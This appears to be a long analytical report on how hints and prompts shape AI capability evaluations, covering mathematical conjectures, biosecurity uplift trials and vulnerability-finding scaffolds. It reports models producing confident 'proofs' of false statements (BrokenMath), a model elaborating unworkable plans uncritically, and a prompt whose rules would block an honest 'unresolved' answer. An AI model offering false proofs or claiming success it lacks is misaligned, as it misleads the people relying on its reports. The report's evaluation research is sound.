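A short calculation confirms that its determinant is −2 everywhere. Yet the map sends three different points, (1, −3/2, 13/2), (−1, 3/2, 13/2) and (0, 0, −1/4), to (−1/4, 0, 0), which anyone can check with school arithmetic.

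Finding the map is much harder. The mathematician Terence Tao explains why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. For a map of this degree, the determinant could have 1,329 non-constant coefficients, all of which must be zero. (Tao's post gives 1,299, an arithmetic error.) A general map of the same degree has only 360 coefficients to adjust, so Tao concludes that brute force was highly unlikely to find it.

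Mathematicians explained the counterexample only afterwards. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can be the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same product. This makes the multiplication three-to-one, and the counterexample is a carefully chosen slice of it. Tao still has no fully satisfying geometric explanation for why the slice is ordinary three-dimensional space.

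Nobody appears to have published a test of whether other models can find the counterexample when told that it exists. The test would be easy to grade, and models whose training ended before July 2026 could still take it without internet access. An evaluator could ask for a proof or disproof in some runs, say that the conjecture is false in others, and also give the dimension or degree in the rest. Comparing the first two groups would measure how much an existence hint helps with a real discovery.

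### Telling a model that a proof exists

The cycle double cover conjecture is about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. A bridge is a line whose removal would split a connected part of the graph in two. The conjecture was that in any finite graph without a bridge, one can choose loops that together use every line exactly twice. Mathematicians first posed it about 50 years before OpenAI published *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* in July 2026. OpenAI also published the prompt it had given GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra.

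OpenAI's *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"* instructs the model to assume that "a complete affirmative proof exists", not to answer that the problem is open, and to work for at least eight hours before thinking of giving up.

This looks like an existence hint and a direction hint together. But a sentence in a prompt carries information about the answer only if its author would have written something else had the answer been different. If an experimenter writes "a proof exists" above every conjecture, the sentence encourages the model without informing it. It becomes a real hint when an evaluator writes it only above statements with known proofs. The model can't tell which of these the author is doing, so it may work equally hard in both cases, but the sentence is true more often in the second.

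Unless somebody at OpenAI already had a proof, the sentence was a guess, though a fairly safe one about whether the conjecture was true. If mathematicians gave the conjecture a 90 per cent chance of being true, learning that it was true would provide only about 0.15 bits of information. The belief that an answer is within reach matters much more, because it affects when a solver gives up. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026) that most of the prompt is there to make the model put in the necessary effort.

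An attacker who doesn't know whether a program contains a flaw can still tell a model that it does, and so get the extra persistence that an existence hint brings. But a true hint also ensures that the search isn't wasted on a program with no flaw, and this attacker can't get that benefit.

The prompt also suggests mathematical approaches, such as flows and embeddings, and lists specific mistakes to check for, including reductions that introduce a bridge and arguments that assume an equivalent form of the conjecture. An expert could have compiled these from earlier failed attempts. They are much less than a proof strategy, but they provide mathematical information as well as encouragement. Most of the remaining text describes how to organise up to 64 agents, for example by withholding the favoured approach from most of them in the early rounds.

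OpenAI did not publish matching runs with these parts removed, so nobody can say which of them mattered. The eight-hour minimum may not have mattered, since the run took just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. The 64 parallel agents could together have done about 60 hours of work, which would meet the minimum, or the model may have ignored the instruction.

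### When there is nothing to prove

The same encouragement can do harm if the statement is false. Petrov and colleagues measured this in *BrokenMath*, whose 501 altered problems include requests for counterexamples that don't exist. DeepSeek-V3.1 offered proofs of 70.1 per cent of the false statements, the highest rate of any model tested, although it could solve nearly half of the original problems. The rate for GPT-5 was 28.5 per cent.

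GPT-5 solved 58.3 per cent of the original problems. If an evaluator gave it equal numbers of true and false statements and asked it to prove them all, at these rates about a third of its apparent successes would be "proofs" of false statements. Flawed proofs of true statements would add to these errors.

Checking helps only partly. When the prompt asked models to validate the problem first, DeepSeek's rate fell by 34.4 percentage points. The rate for Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 55.5 to 43.1 per cent when it repeatedly checked and revised its own work, and to 32.1 per cent when the instructions also included a warning about false premises. Having a model choose the best of four answers helped less, because the model often chose a false proof over an honest answer. These results come from competition problems and mostly from 2025 models, so the rates for newer systems on research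 problems may be quite different.

OpenAI's prompt guards against false proofs by assigning some agents to attack every candidate. But its instructions conflict on what the model should do if no proof survives. One passage calls for the strongest partial result and the remaining gap, while a later one allows the model to return only with a complete proof. If the conjecture had been false, a model that followed the later instruction could never have finished honestly.

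In their first round, Jenne and colleagues instead told the model not to assume that a statement was true just because somebody had conjectured it, and that a gap in a claimed proof was far worse than an honest "unresolved". The model left 118 of the 200 conjectures unresolved. In the second round, they told a stronger version not to infer that a problem was unsolvable just because it was labelled open, and it proposed answers to 26 of the 118. Because this version was stronger and could build on the first attempt, the change in instructions may have contributed nothing.

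### Advice from an engineer, a student and an expert

*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares practical advice with mathematical hints. In its tasks, an agent has to convince an automatic verifier that something is true by answering its challenges. One task starts with two graphs that differ in structure. The verifier secretly picks one and shuffles the labels on its points, and the agent has to identify which graph it was. An agent that keeps answering correctly must have found a structural difference between the graphs.

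GPT-5.6-Terra attempted 40 of these tasks without advice and with three kinds of advice.

| Advice | Content | Tasks solved, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 9 |
| Engineer | Practical tips, such as recording the verifier's messages and leaving time to submit | 14 |
| Student | A general direction, such as looking for a property that shuffling cannot change | 9 |
| Expert | How this particular instance was built, and a strategy for solving it | 22 |

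The engineer's tips contain nothing about the answer, so the five extra successes came from elicitation. The improvement is probably real, since Terra's score without advice barely varied over three runs (an average of 9.3 with a standard deviation of 0.6).

The student's hint improved the model's approach but not its score, so an evaluator who looked only at the scores would conclude that the hint had no effect. With the hint, the model's basic method was inadequate on 18 tasks, down from 24, but it failed despite having broadly the right method on 13, up from 7.

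The expert's hint was by far the most useful. It took Terra to the level of a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, which solved an average of 21 of the same tasks without advice. But the gap between 9 and 22 is partly due to how Shu and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept a task only if Sol could solve it when given its hidden structure and a reference solution, and if at least one weaker model failed without them. This selects tasks on which hints make a difference. The tasks also all have solutions, so the study can't show how the same advice would affect a model facing an open problem.

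### Problems whose setters kept the answers

The problems in *First Proof* lie between ordinary test questions and open problems, because their setters had solved them but had not published the proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that every problem is therefore guaranteed to be solvable, and that the setters' proofs are short.

The guarantee excludes unsolvable problems and those with very long solutions, so the remaining problems are easier than typical open ones even if nobody tells the model about the guarantee. A model that recognises the format, or reads about it in the prompt, also gets a hint that a solution exists.

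The first batch of ten problems came out in February 2026. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI says it ran an internal model on all ten, and that at least a couple had been open for years before their setters solved them. The model may have solved five, according to the technology news site The Stack, but OpenAI's researchers had prompted it while it worked and kept no clear records. The rules did not allow human help. Without clear records, nobody can tell whether the researchers only encouraged the model to continue or steered it towards the answers.

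For the second batch, in June, the organisers ran the systems themselves. Thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions without knowing which system had written them. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of the ten problems, as Howlett reports in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (2026). The best system solved six or seven. It used the same ChatGPT model in a scaffold that could consult other companies' models when it got stuck. The counts are uncertain because a few proofs had flaws that may or may not be minor.

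In three of these successes, a system found a different argument from the setters' own, according to Jenne and colleagues. In another, the model carried out a strategy that the setters had thought of but found too tedious to pursue.

### Conjectures chosen at random

Jenne and colleagues picked their 200 conjectures at random, one per paper, to avoid the bias that arises when people hear only about the conjectures that models have solved. Nobody had vetted the conjectures for difficulty, and no problem-setter had the answers.

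Nine of the models' proofs concerned conjectures that somebody had settled in a later preprint, even though the researchers had used two rounds of automatic filtering to remove conjectures that were no longer open. The model could search the web in the first round of attempts, and it made a median of 18 searches per conjecture. In three of the nine cases it also gave an independent argument, but the other six are poor evidence of discovery. Someone may publish a solution that a model can find online after an evaluator selects a problem and before the model attempts it, so evaluators need to check again for solutions after the attempt or block internet access.

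Many of the remaining conjectures may have been easy, since a published conjecture is not always one that somebody has tried hard to prove. An AI reviewer classified about 60 per cent of the counterexamples from the first two rounds as "off-the-shelf", meaning that a specialist would have them on a standard list of things to try. Other counterexamples relied on careless wording. One proposed counterexample was a graph with a single point, which whoever posed the conjecture probably never meant to include.

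Apparent progress in the unresolved attempts is also hard to judge. These attempts contained a median of five to eight lemmas or theorems with proofs and often read as though the answer were close, but neither their length nor the number of results in them predicted whether the next attempt would succeed.

### The attempts behind the successes

The most impressive results come from much larger searches. According to the company statement in eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, OpenAI tested the model that disproved the unit distance conjecture on "a collection of Erdős problems". The statement doesn't give the number of problems. In August 2026, the company announced solutions to ten more problems and claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems had used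 up $2,000 without a solution. Adamczewski and Bloom describe announcements that leave out the number of problems attempted as "a numerator without a denominator".

For its largest release, in October 2026, OpenAI did disclose how many problems it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company posed about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372, or about 9 per cent. OpenAI described 63 per cent of the 372 as full solutions, which is about 6 per cent of the problems posed. Most of the others were special cases. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, so readers cannot tell how much direction the model had on the rest.

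A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving each of 400 open problems will solve about four of them, and has a 98 per cent chance of solving at least one. Another model might solve four of the problems every time and the rest never. Announcements of the two models' results would look the same, but if both models were run again on the four problems they had solved, the first would probably fail on all four and the second would solve them all. A success picked out after the attempts shows that the model can solve the problem at least once, but not how often it would do so.

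Selecting only successes also makes the problems look harder than they were. Mathematicians judge an open problem's difficulty largely by how long it has gone unsolved, and sometimes they overestimate it. A broad search is most likely to solve the problems they have overestimated. Noga Alon was surprised that the cycle double cover proof was short, given how much attention the conjecture had received. Sutherland suspects that a reputation for difficulty keeps people away from some problems that have easy solutions.

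Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, writes that experts are often amazed by these results at first, then look more closely and say that a suitable person could have found the proof easily with the right small hint. Experts would react this way if the problems were easier than their reputations, but hindsight would also produce this reaction, so the reaction can't settle how hard the problems were.

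Famous results may also give a misleading picture of what models are good at. Gowers observed in August that nearly all of the most famous problems solved by AI had been settled by finding an example or counterexample, and he suggested that models do best when they can try many ideas until one works. In the October release, only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples. The models may have improved in those two months, but Gowers's list was also short and limited to the results that had attracted the most attention.

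The success rate depends heavily on how somebody chose the problems.

| Problems | How they were chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *First Proof*, second batch | Already solved by the setters | ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved 4 or 5 of 10 |
| Jenne and colleagues | At random from new papers | Answers proposed for 125 of 200; an AI reviewer accepted 84% of these |
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 open problems | 372 results, about 234 of them full solutions |
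| *FrontierMath Erdős* | The most difficult and interesting Erdős problems still open | GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68; four other models solved none |

For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the 68 problems in advance and gave each model up to $300 and 72 hours per problem. The models could prove or disprove each statement, so the wording didn't reveal whether it was true. A success had to be a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This rules out false proofs, but a model that finds a correct argument can still fail to translate it into Lean.

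The low scores also reflect a selection effect, which makes them understate what models can do on open problems in general, whereas a list of announced breakthroughs overstates it. People had already tried AI systems on many of Erdős's problems, and Bloom chose from those that remained. The unit distance problem was no longer eligible because a model had solved it.

The cost of a discovery should include the failed attempts, as it did in the OpenBSD search. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result in the October release used $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the search cost about $1,100 to $11,000 per result, or up to $17,000 per full solution. That average is useful to someone who would accept a solution to any problem on a long list. Trying to solve one particular problem could cost far more and still fail.

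## Biology: expert questions, human trials and rediscovery of unpublished results

Evaluators can let a model search for a new proof and then check the result, but they can't responsibly do the same with a new biological weapon, because confirming that it works would mean making it. They instead use tasks that are harmless, already solved or confined to paper, and most of these reveal that success is possible.

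### Questions with settled answers

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a set of multiple-choice questions about practical problems in virology experiments. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed it with the Center for AI Safety. The leading model in the original test answered 43.8 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 22.1 per cent for virologists working within their own areas, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 per cent of the experts.

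Later models did better, but their scores have levelled off. Anthropic reported 57 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 58 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. Differences of a few points mean little on this test. When Anthropic updated the software that runs the test, Mythos 5 went from three points behind Claude Opus 5 to four points ahead.

A troubleshooting question gives an existence hint, because it implies that something went wrong and that somebody knows how to fix it. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) explains how this works in ProtocolQA, a similar set of 82 multiple-choice questions. The question writers took published laboratory protocols and changed or removed a step. The model reads about the resulting failure and picks the correction. The fault is therefore always in the protocol, and the right correction is always among the options.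 A researcher whose experiment has failed can't assume either, because the cause might be a contaminated sample, a faulty instrument or a mistaken idea that no change to the protocol would rescue.

The virologists who took the VCT had the same hints as the models, so the comparison is fair for this kind of question. It doesn't show that a model would be better than a virologist at deciding whether a failed experiment is worth repairing.

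Grading against a known answer can also penalise good work. On one of Anthropic's longer virology tasks, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, while the older Mythos Preview scored 0.81. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps that earn marks. In another Anthropic test, models must design DNA that would get past the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic warns that the automatic grader may reject approaches that could work and pass designs that would fail.

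Evaluators don't always know whether their questions are solvable. Anthropic gave its BioMysteryBench questions on analysing biological data to panels of up to five experts. At least one expert solved each of 76 questions, but the experts solved none of the other 23. The Decoder reports that Anthropic can't tell whether those 23 are impossible or just very hard. A model attempting them is in a position closer to a researcher's, since even the person who set the question can't be sure that the data are sufficient. Mythos Preview scored 82.6 per cent on the 76 questions that experts solved, and results on the other 23 were less reliable.

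### One sentence of advice

The closest thing in biology to a controlled test of a hint comes from *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which has 20 tasks built from the records of real laboratories. It was made by Gamow Labs, a company that makes such tasks for AI developers. Each task stops where the laboratory had to decide what to do next. The agent gets the records up to that point and has to choose. A grader then compares its choice with the laboratory's, using 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria.

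The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 per cent of the criteria. Across the five agents tested, the pass rate was 47 per cent on criteria about what something was, but only 21 per cent on those that required a choice or a ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

Reilly and colleagues then chose five tasks in which every agent had made the wrong decision and added one sentence to each, directing the agent to evidence it already had without giving the answer. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in all five tasks, and its average score on them rose from about 33 to 64 per cent.

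Luck is an unlikely explanation. If Astra had a 50 per cent chance of getting each decision right on a second attempt, it would get all five right only about 3 per cent of the time. But the researchers ran each hinted task only once, didn't rerun the tasks without the hint for comparison, and picked the tasks because the agents had failed them. The results therefore can't show how much a hint would help on an average task.

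The hints were also more informative than they look. In one task, four of the five agents had already designed the right experiment but ranked it second. The hint was to put first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a bystander, which comes close to telling the agent to swap its top two. Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models already have the knowledge but do not reliably use it. That seems right for these five decisions, but somebody who knew the answer had to choose which piece of evidence to mention, and a researcher facing a new problem has no such help.

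### Novices in a real laboratory

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people by comparing a group that has the model with a group that doesn't. The most recent randomised laboratory trial of novices appears to be the one that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. It gave 77 of them access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, and gave the other 76 only the internet.

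The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used a virus that does not cause disease. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Only four people in the model group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) succeeded. In the model group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the internet group, but this difference could be chance (P = 0.059). Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The model group also got further through the procedures, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers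 tracked.

The main result is weak evidence that models don't help. Before the trial, the researchers assumed success rates of about 19 per cent without a model and 40 per cent with one. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Participants got much less guidance than the VCT gives. The organisers set a goal for each task but supplied no protocol, no training except in safety and using models, and no list of materials, so participants had to choose from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Even so, they knew a lot that an attacker starting from nothing would not. The laboratory was already equipped, the goals were achievable, and the inventory contained the right materials. The tasks were also already defined and in order. For the DNA task, participants could submit samples daily and learn within 24 hours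 whether they had made the correct product.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands

Many people took the trial as evidence that laboratory work depends on practical skill that a chatbot can't teach. A reanalysis published in November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, suggests that bad advice also contributed to the result. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans worked with colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND to study the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

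One step in the DNA task, choosing the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, needs no manual skill. In the original analysis, 56 people in the model group had chosen correctly, but only 12 of them (21 per cent) finished the task, which made the practical work look like the main obstacle. However, many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. If those 29 are the right comparison, the success rate for the practical work was as high as 41 per cent. Those 29 may have been more skilful than the others, though, so the others might not have done as well even with better advice.

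The 27 people who used the wrong pieces could have avoided the problem with one sentence from somebody who knew the answer. None of the participants got such a hint, so the trial can't show how many would have finished with one. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and they expect that a new trial could show a larger benefit.

Models helped novices far more on tasks that required only a computer than in the laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. Novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. The models alone often did better than novices using them,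 so the novices were not using the models' full abilities. The difference from the laboratory trial could have several causes, including the models, the tasks and the physical work. Neither study varied what participants knew about the solution, so neither can show how much of the benefit depends on that knowledge.

### A developer's own trial

To test Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave PhD-level biologists with no background in weapons 16 hours each to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The procedure was difficult but already published. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

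| Who wrote the protocol | Number of protocols | Mean critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Anthropic reports that the biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet. However, nobody produced a complete protocol, and the average did not come close to the 1.8 failures Anthropic had set as the mark of a notable capability. The groups are small and the conditions differed. For instance, biologists with Opus 4.5 did better than those with the newer Opus 4.6, but they had four days to use their 16 hours, while the others had three.

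The graders in this trial had the answer, so Anthropic ran another in which nobody did, to test whether models help with new threats as well as known ones. Ten biologists with Mythos Preview had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Outside experts judged that none of the plans was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They also noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5 and five teams of three non-experts, all the teams chose the same class of agent, and every plan had critical gaps.

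These results fit the view of Anthropic's expert testers that Mythos Preview was strong at combining published work and weak at producing new approaches. But the two kinds of trial differ in the task, the grading and sometimes the participants, so comparing them can't show how much it helps to know that a solution exists.

An exercise on crop protection gave a more favourable picture of models on open-ended problems. Teams planned a defence against an imaginary engineered plant disease, helped by Mythos 5 and a specialist in using models. According to Anthropic, two of the three teams of general biologists outscored all three teams that included plant-disease specialists. The graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, rather than 16 hours. With Mythos 5.1, the teams with plant-disease specialists scored slightly higher than the general biologists.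 No team worked without a model, so the exercise did not directly measure how much the models helped. The graders also judged the plans only on paper, so a plan that scored well could still fail in the field.

### Hints can hide uplift

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend at least three groups for an uplift trial: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. They measure uplift as a ratio,

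*U* = success rate with the model / success rate without it.

A hint can lower this ratio by making the task easier for the control group. If 1 per cent of people succeed without a model and 10 per cent with one, *U* is 10. With a good hint, the rates might rise to 40 and 60 per cent. The model would then add 20 percentage points instead of 9, but *U* would fall to 1.5. The ratio also has a ceiling, because the success rate with the model can't exceed 100 per cent. In the cell-growing task, 55.3 per cent of the control group succeeded, so *U* could not have been above 1.8 however good the models were.

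A hint could also raise measured uplift, if a novice needs it to ask the model a useful question. To find out which effect is larger, an evaluator would have to run each of the three groups with and without the hint, for six groups in all. Nobody appears to have published a trial like this in biology. It would be expensive, since the laboratory trial had about 75 people in each of two groups and was still too small.

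### Tests on unpublished data

Evaluators can rule out memorized answers by using unpublished data. In a test that Anthropic runs with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, the model gets RNA sequences with scores but isn't told what the scores measure. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that score highly. Since 2018, Dyno has given the same task to 57 people with relevant skills, and recent Claude models perform about as well as the best of them.

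Anthropic also ran the task with a large hint, giving the models eight reports from earlier attempts by Mythos Preview, along with the scores of those attempts. For most models, the reports improved the designs and the predictions for the best sequences, but had little effect on predictions across all sequences or made them worse. Anthropic suspects that the models concentrated on the best sequences at the expense of the rest. Mythos 5.1 was an exception and improved on every measure.

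The runs with the reports also had 24 hours instead of two and twice as many tokens, so comparing them with the unhinted runs can't separate the value of the hint from the value of the extra time and tokens.

In a second test, models predicted which of 1,000 unpublished variants of a harmless virus's outer shell would assemble properly. Some runs included public data about a different strain of the virus. Several models, including Mythos Preview, did worse with this data than without it, while Mythos 5 was unaffected. As with the commit hint in the wolfSSL experiment, information that looked relevant sometimes misled models.

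### Google's AI co-scientist

Researchers who have confirmed a result but not yet published it can ask a model to reach it independently. The best-known case involves Google's AI co-scientist, a system of cooperating agents that proposes and ranks research hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his colleagues tried the system shortly before Google announced it in February 2025.

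Penadés's team wanted to know how certain pieces of DNA had spread to many species of bacteria. These pieces travel inside a protein shell, as a virus does, but need a tail to get into a new cell. They take their tails from viruses that infect bacteria, and each kind of tail works on only some species. After years of work, the team had found that the pieces can use tails from several different viruses, which lets them enter different species. The co-scientist ranked this explanation first within two days.

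News reports at first said that a machine had solved in 48 hours what had taken scientists a decade. In March 2025, New Scientist reported that the system had been working with a paper the team published in 2023, which showed that these pieces of DNA steal tails from viruses. Penadés acknowledged that all the parts of the answer had already been published, though nobody had put them together.

The 2023 paper is close to a mechanism hint on the ladder of information. The remaining step was to realise that the tails could come from a wider range of viruses, a substantive step that the people who knew the subject best had been slow to take. New Scientist suggested that the team had been held back by its belief that the tails came only from viruses in the same cell, and that the system may have missed this supposed limit. If so, not knowing about the limit may have helped the system.

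The question was also a hint, because the team that chose it knew it had an answer and knew which earlier work was relevant. Nobody appears to have published a run in which the system was given the same question without the 2023 paper, or had to find a promising question itself. The case is good evidence that the system could complete a nearly finished argument, but it doesn't show how much of the argument the system could have built itself.

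The comparison of two days with a decade is also misleading because the team spent most of its time on work the system did not do, including the experiments that showed the explanation was right. If the team had not already done those experiments, the co-scientist's first choice would have been one plausible hypothesis among several.

### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

CRISPR is a defence system in bacteria that scientists have turned into a tool for editing genes. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. The search took about 20,000 agent-hours if every agent worked throughout. This looks much more like blind discovery than the co-scientist case does, since Anthropic did not claim to have an answer in advance.

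The dispute is about whether somebody else already had the answer. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Hunt reported his account for CNN in October in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (Recul, 2026) also describes the dispute as being over his unpublished doctoral work. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

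In September, The New York Times had reported Anthropic's reply that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them. If so, the Copenhagen work could not have reached the agents through training, and the biologists could not have read it in the logs. But this does not address Mestre's preferred explanation. A person who knows the field can give a location hint by choosing which databases to search, what kind of pattern to look for or which early results to follow up, without having seen anybody's unpublished work.

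Two groups could also have found the same thing independently, because the DNA databases are open to everyone. Anthropic could help settle the question by publishing the instructions it gave the agents and a record of each time a person intervened. An outside group could then repeat the search with only the most general instructions, but no such comparison has been published.

The discovery was also incomplete, because in early October nobody yet knew what the enzyme system does. Agents can search a database in hours, but researchers have to find an enzyme's function in the laboratory.

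### A different answer that also works

The co-scientist passed its test by giving the same answer as the researchers. A model could fail such a test by giving a different answer that is just as good. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in machine learning rather than biology.

The researchers started with 1,214 papers from a leading machine-learning conference. A language model read each abstract and described the problem without the solution. Other models then proposed a method for each problem and revised it until critics accepted it. More than 70 per cent of the proposals addressed the problem, but less than 19 per cent matched the published solution.

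These results show that a problem statement written by someone who knows the solution can still allow several approaches. An evaluator who counted only answers that matched the known solution would have missed most of the successes.

The success rate is less certain than the match rate, because nobody ran the proposed methods. One of the language models that had proposed solutions graded them. Mishra and colleagues checked the grading against the opinions of 20 researchers, who compared proposals with published solutions without knowing which was which. When the researchers had a preference, they thought the model's version solved the problem better 73.5 per cent of the time. But they too were judging untested plans, and the published methods were at a disadvantage because they had been used on real data.

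The same reasoning applies to only some of biology. There may be several ways to grow a cell or assemble a piece of DNA, so a marking scheme based on one of them will underrate a model that uses another. LabBench has this weakness because it scores agents against one laboratory's decisions. But if the question is about how nature works, such as how a piece of DNA spreads, a model's alternative explanation may be sensible and original but false, and only an experiment can show whether it is true.

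### When a check takes months

A hint saves more time when checking is slow, as in the earlier software example. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking costs almost nothing, with biomedical research, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

Suppose a laboratory has 16 equally likely explanations for something and needs two months to test each one. If it tests them one at a time in random order, it will need 8.5 tests on average, or 17 months. A hint that names the right explanation gives four bits of information and reduces this to a single test, saving 15 months on average. A large laboratory could run several tests at once, which would save time but not materials.

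An existence hint also matters more when tests are unreliable. Suppose the experiment missed a correct explanation 20 per cent of the time. After 32 months without a positive result, a laboratory that knew one of the 16 explanations was right would test them all again, while most other laboratories would move on.

Some biological checks are quick. The novices who chose the wrong pieces of DNA could have discovered the mistake on a computer before starting any lab work. A good model can make such checks itself, so hints about that part of the work should become less valuable as models improve, though checks that require growing cells will still be slow.

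A laboratory with confirmed but unpublished results could measure the value of a hint without waiting for new experiments. It could give a system only the question in some runs, and in others also tell it that an answer exists, supply the relevant earlier paper or describe the general mechanism. It would also need questions whose most obvious explanations had failed in the laboratory, so that a system that always proposes something plausible would sometimes be wrong. The co-scientist team had most of what such an experiment needs in 2025, but nobody appears to have published one.

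## Elicitation studies: when the scaffold supplies the hint

Evaluators who try to get a model's best performance may give it help that also contains part of the answer, as Anthropic did in its RNA test.

Evaluators have good reason to help the model. A skilled attacker would give it tools and try many prompts, so a test that does neither may miss a dangerous capability. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques: prompts that encourage planning, tools such as a command line, picking the best of several answers, scaffolds that guide revision, and several copies of the model that criticise one another. It estimates that the gain could match that from five to twenty times more training compute.

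Evaluators can leak answers into this help by accident. If they adjust a prompt until the model passes certain tasks, and then report its score on those same tasks, the score comes from a prompt that the answers helped shape. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests tuning on roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the tasks and reporting results only on the rest, which the evaluators do not look at while tuning. Holding out tasks does not remove a hint that comes with every task, such as the name of the flawed file.

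### A test for fair help

A simple test is to ask whether somebody who did not know the solution could have produced the same help.

| Help | Could somebody without the solution have produced it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A list of tools | Yes, if every task comes with the same tools | Fair |
| A ranked list of files | Yes, if whoever ranked them did not know where the flaw was | Fair, if the agent has to work down the list |
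| A general checklist of flaw types | Yes | Fair |
| A checklist written after seeing the flaw | No | A hint about the type or mechanism |
| A list of subtasks taken from a reference solution | No | A hint about the route, and that it works |
| A message that the last attempt failed | It depends on how the sender knows | Fair if anyone could run the check, otherwise a hint |

Applying the test requires knowing how the evaluator chose the help, as well as what it says. Anyone could write "Check the length fields" without knowing the flaw. But if an evaluator picks it from 30 equally likely tips because the flaw is a missing length check, the choice reveals about 4.9 bits of information. A tool list can also reveal information if the evaluator adds a memory checker only when the flaw involves memory. Evaluators can guard against this by giving the same text and tools with every task.

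The message about failure is the hardest case. If it reports only that a program did not crash, the agent could have seen that for itself. But if the agent reports a genuine flaw and the grader rejects it because the benchmark is built around a different one, the rejection is an existence hint, because the agent can infer that there is something else to find.

The test should count help as fair only if someone who knows nothing about the flaw could produce it reliably, because such a person could also name the right file by luck. The evaluator should count the work of producing that help against the model's budget. An expert who has never seen the flaw may give excellent advice, but the score then measures what the model can do for an attacker who has an expert's help.

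### One scaffold, four models

Fair help can greatly change a score. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) used an open-source scaffold to search about 150 files of a real program whose flaws were not yet public. The scaffold picks out suspicious files, has an agent investigate them, and has the same model review its reports. Other models reviewed the new findings that passed this review, and a working demonstration had to confirm each one.

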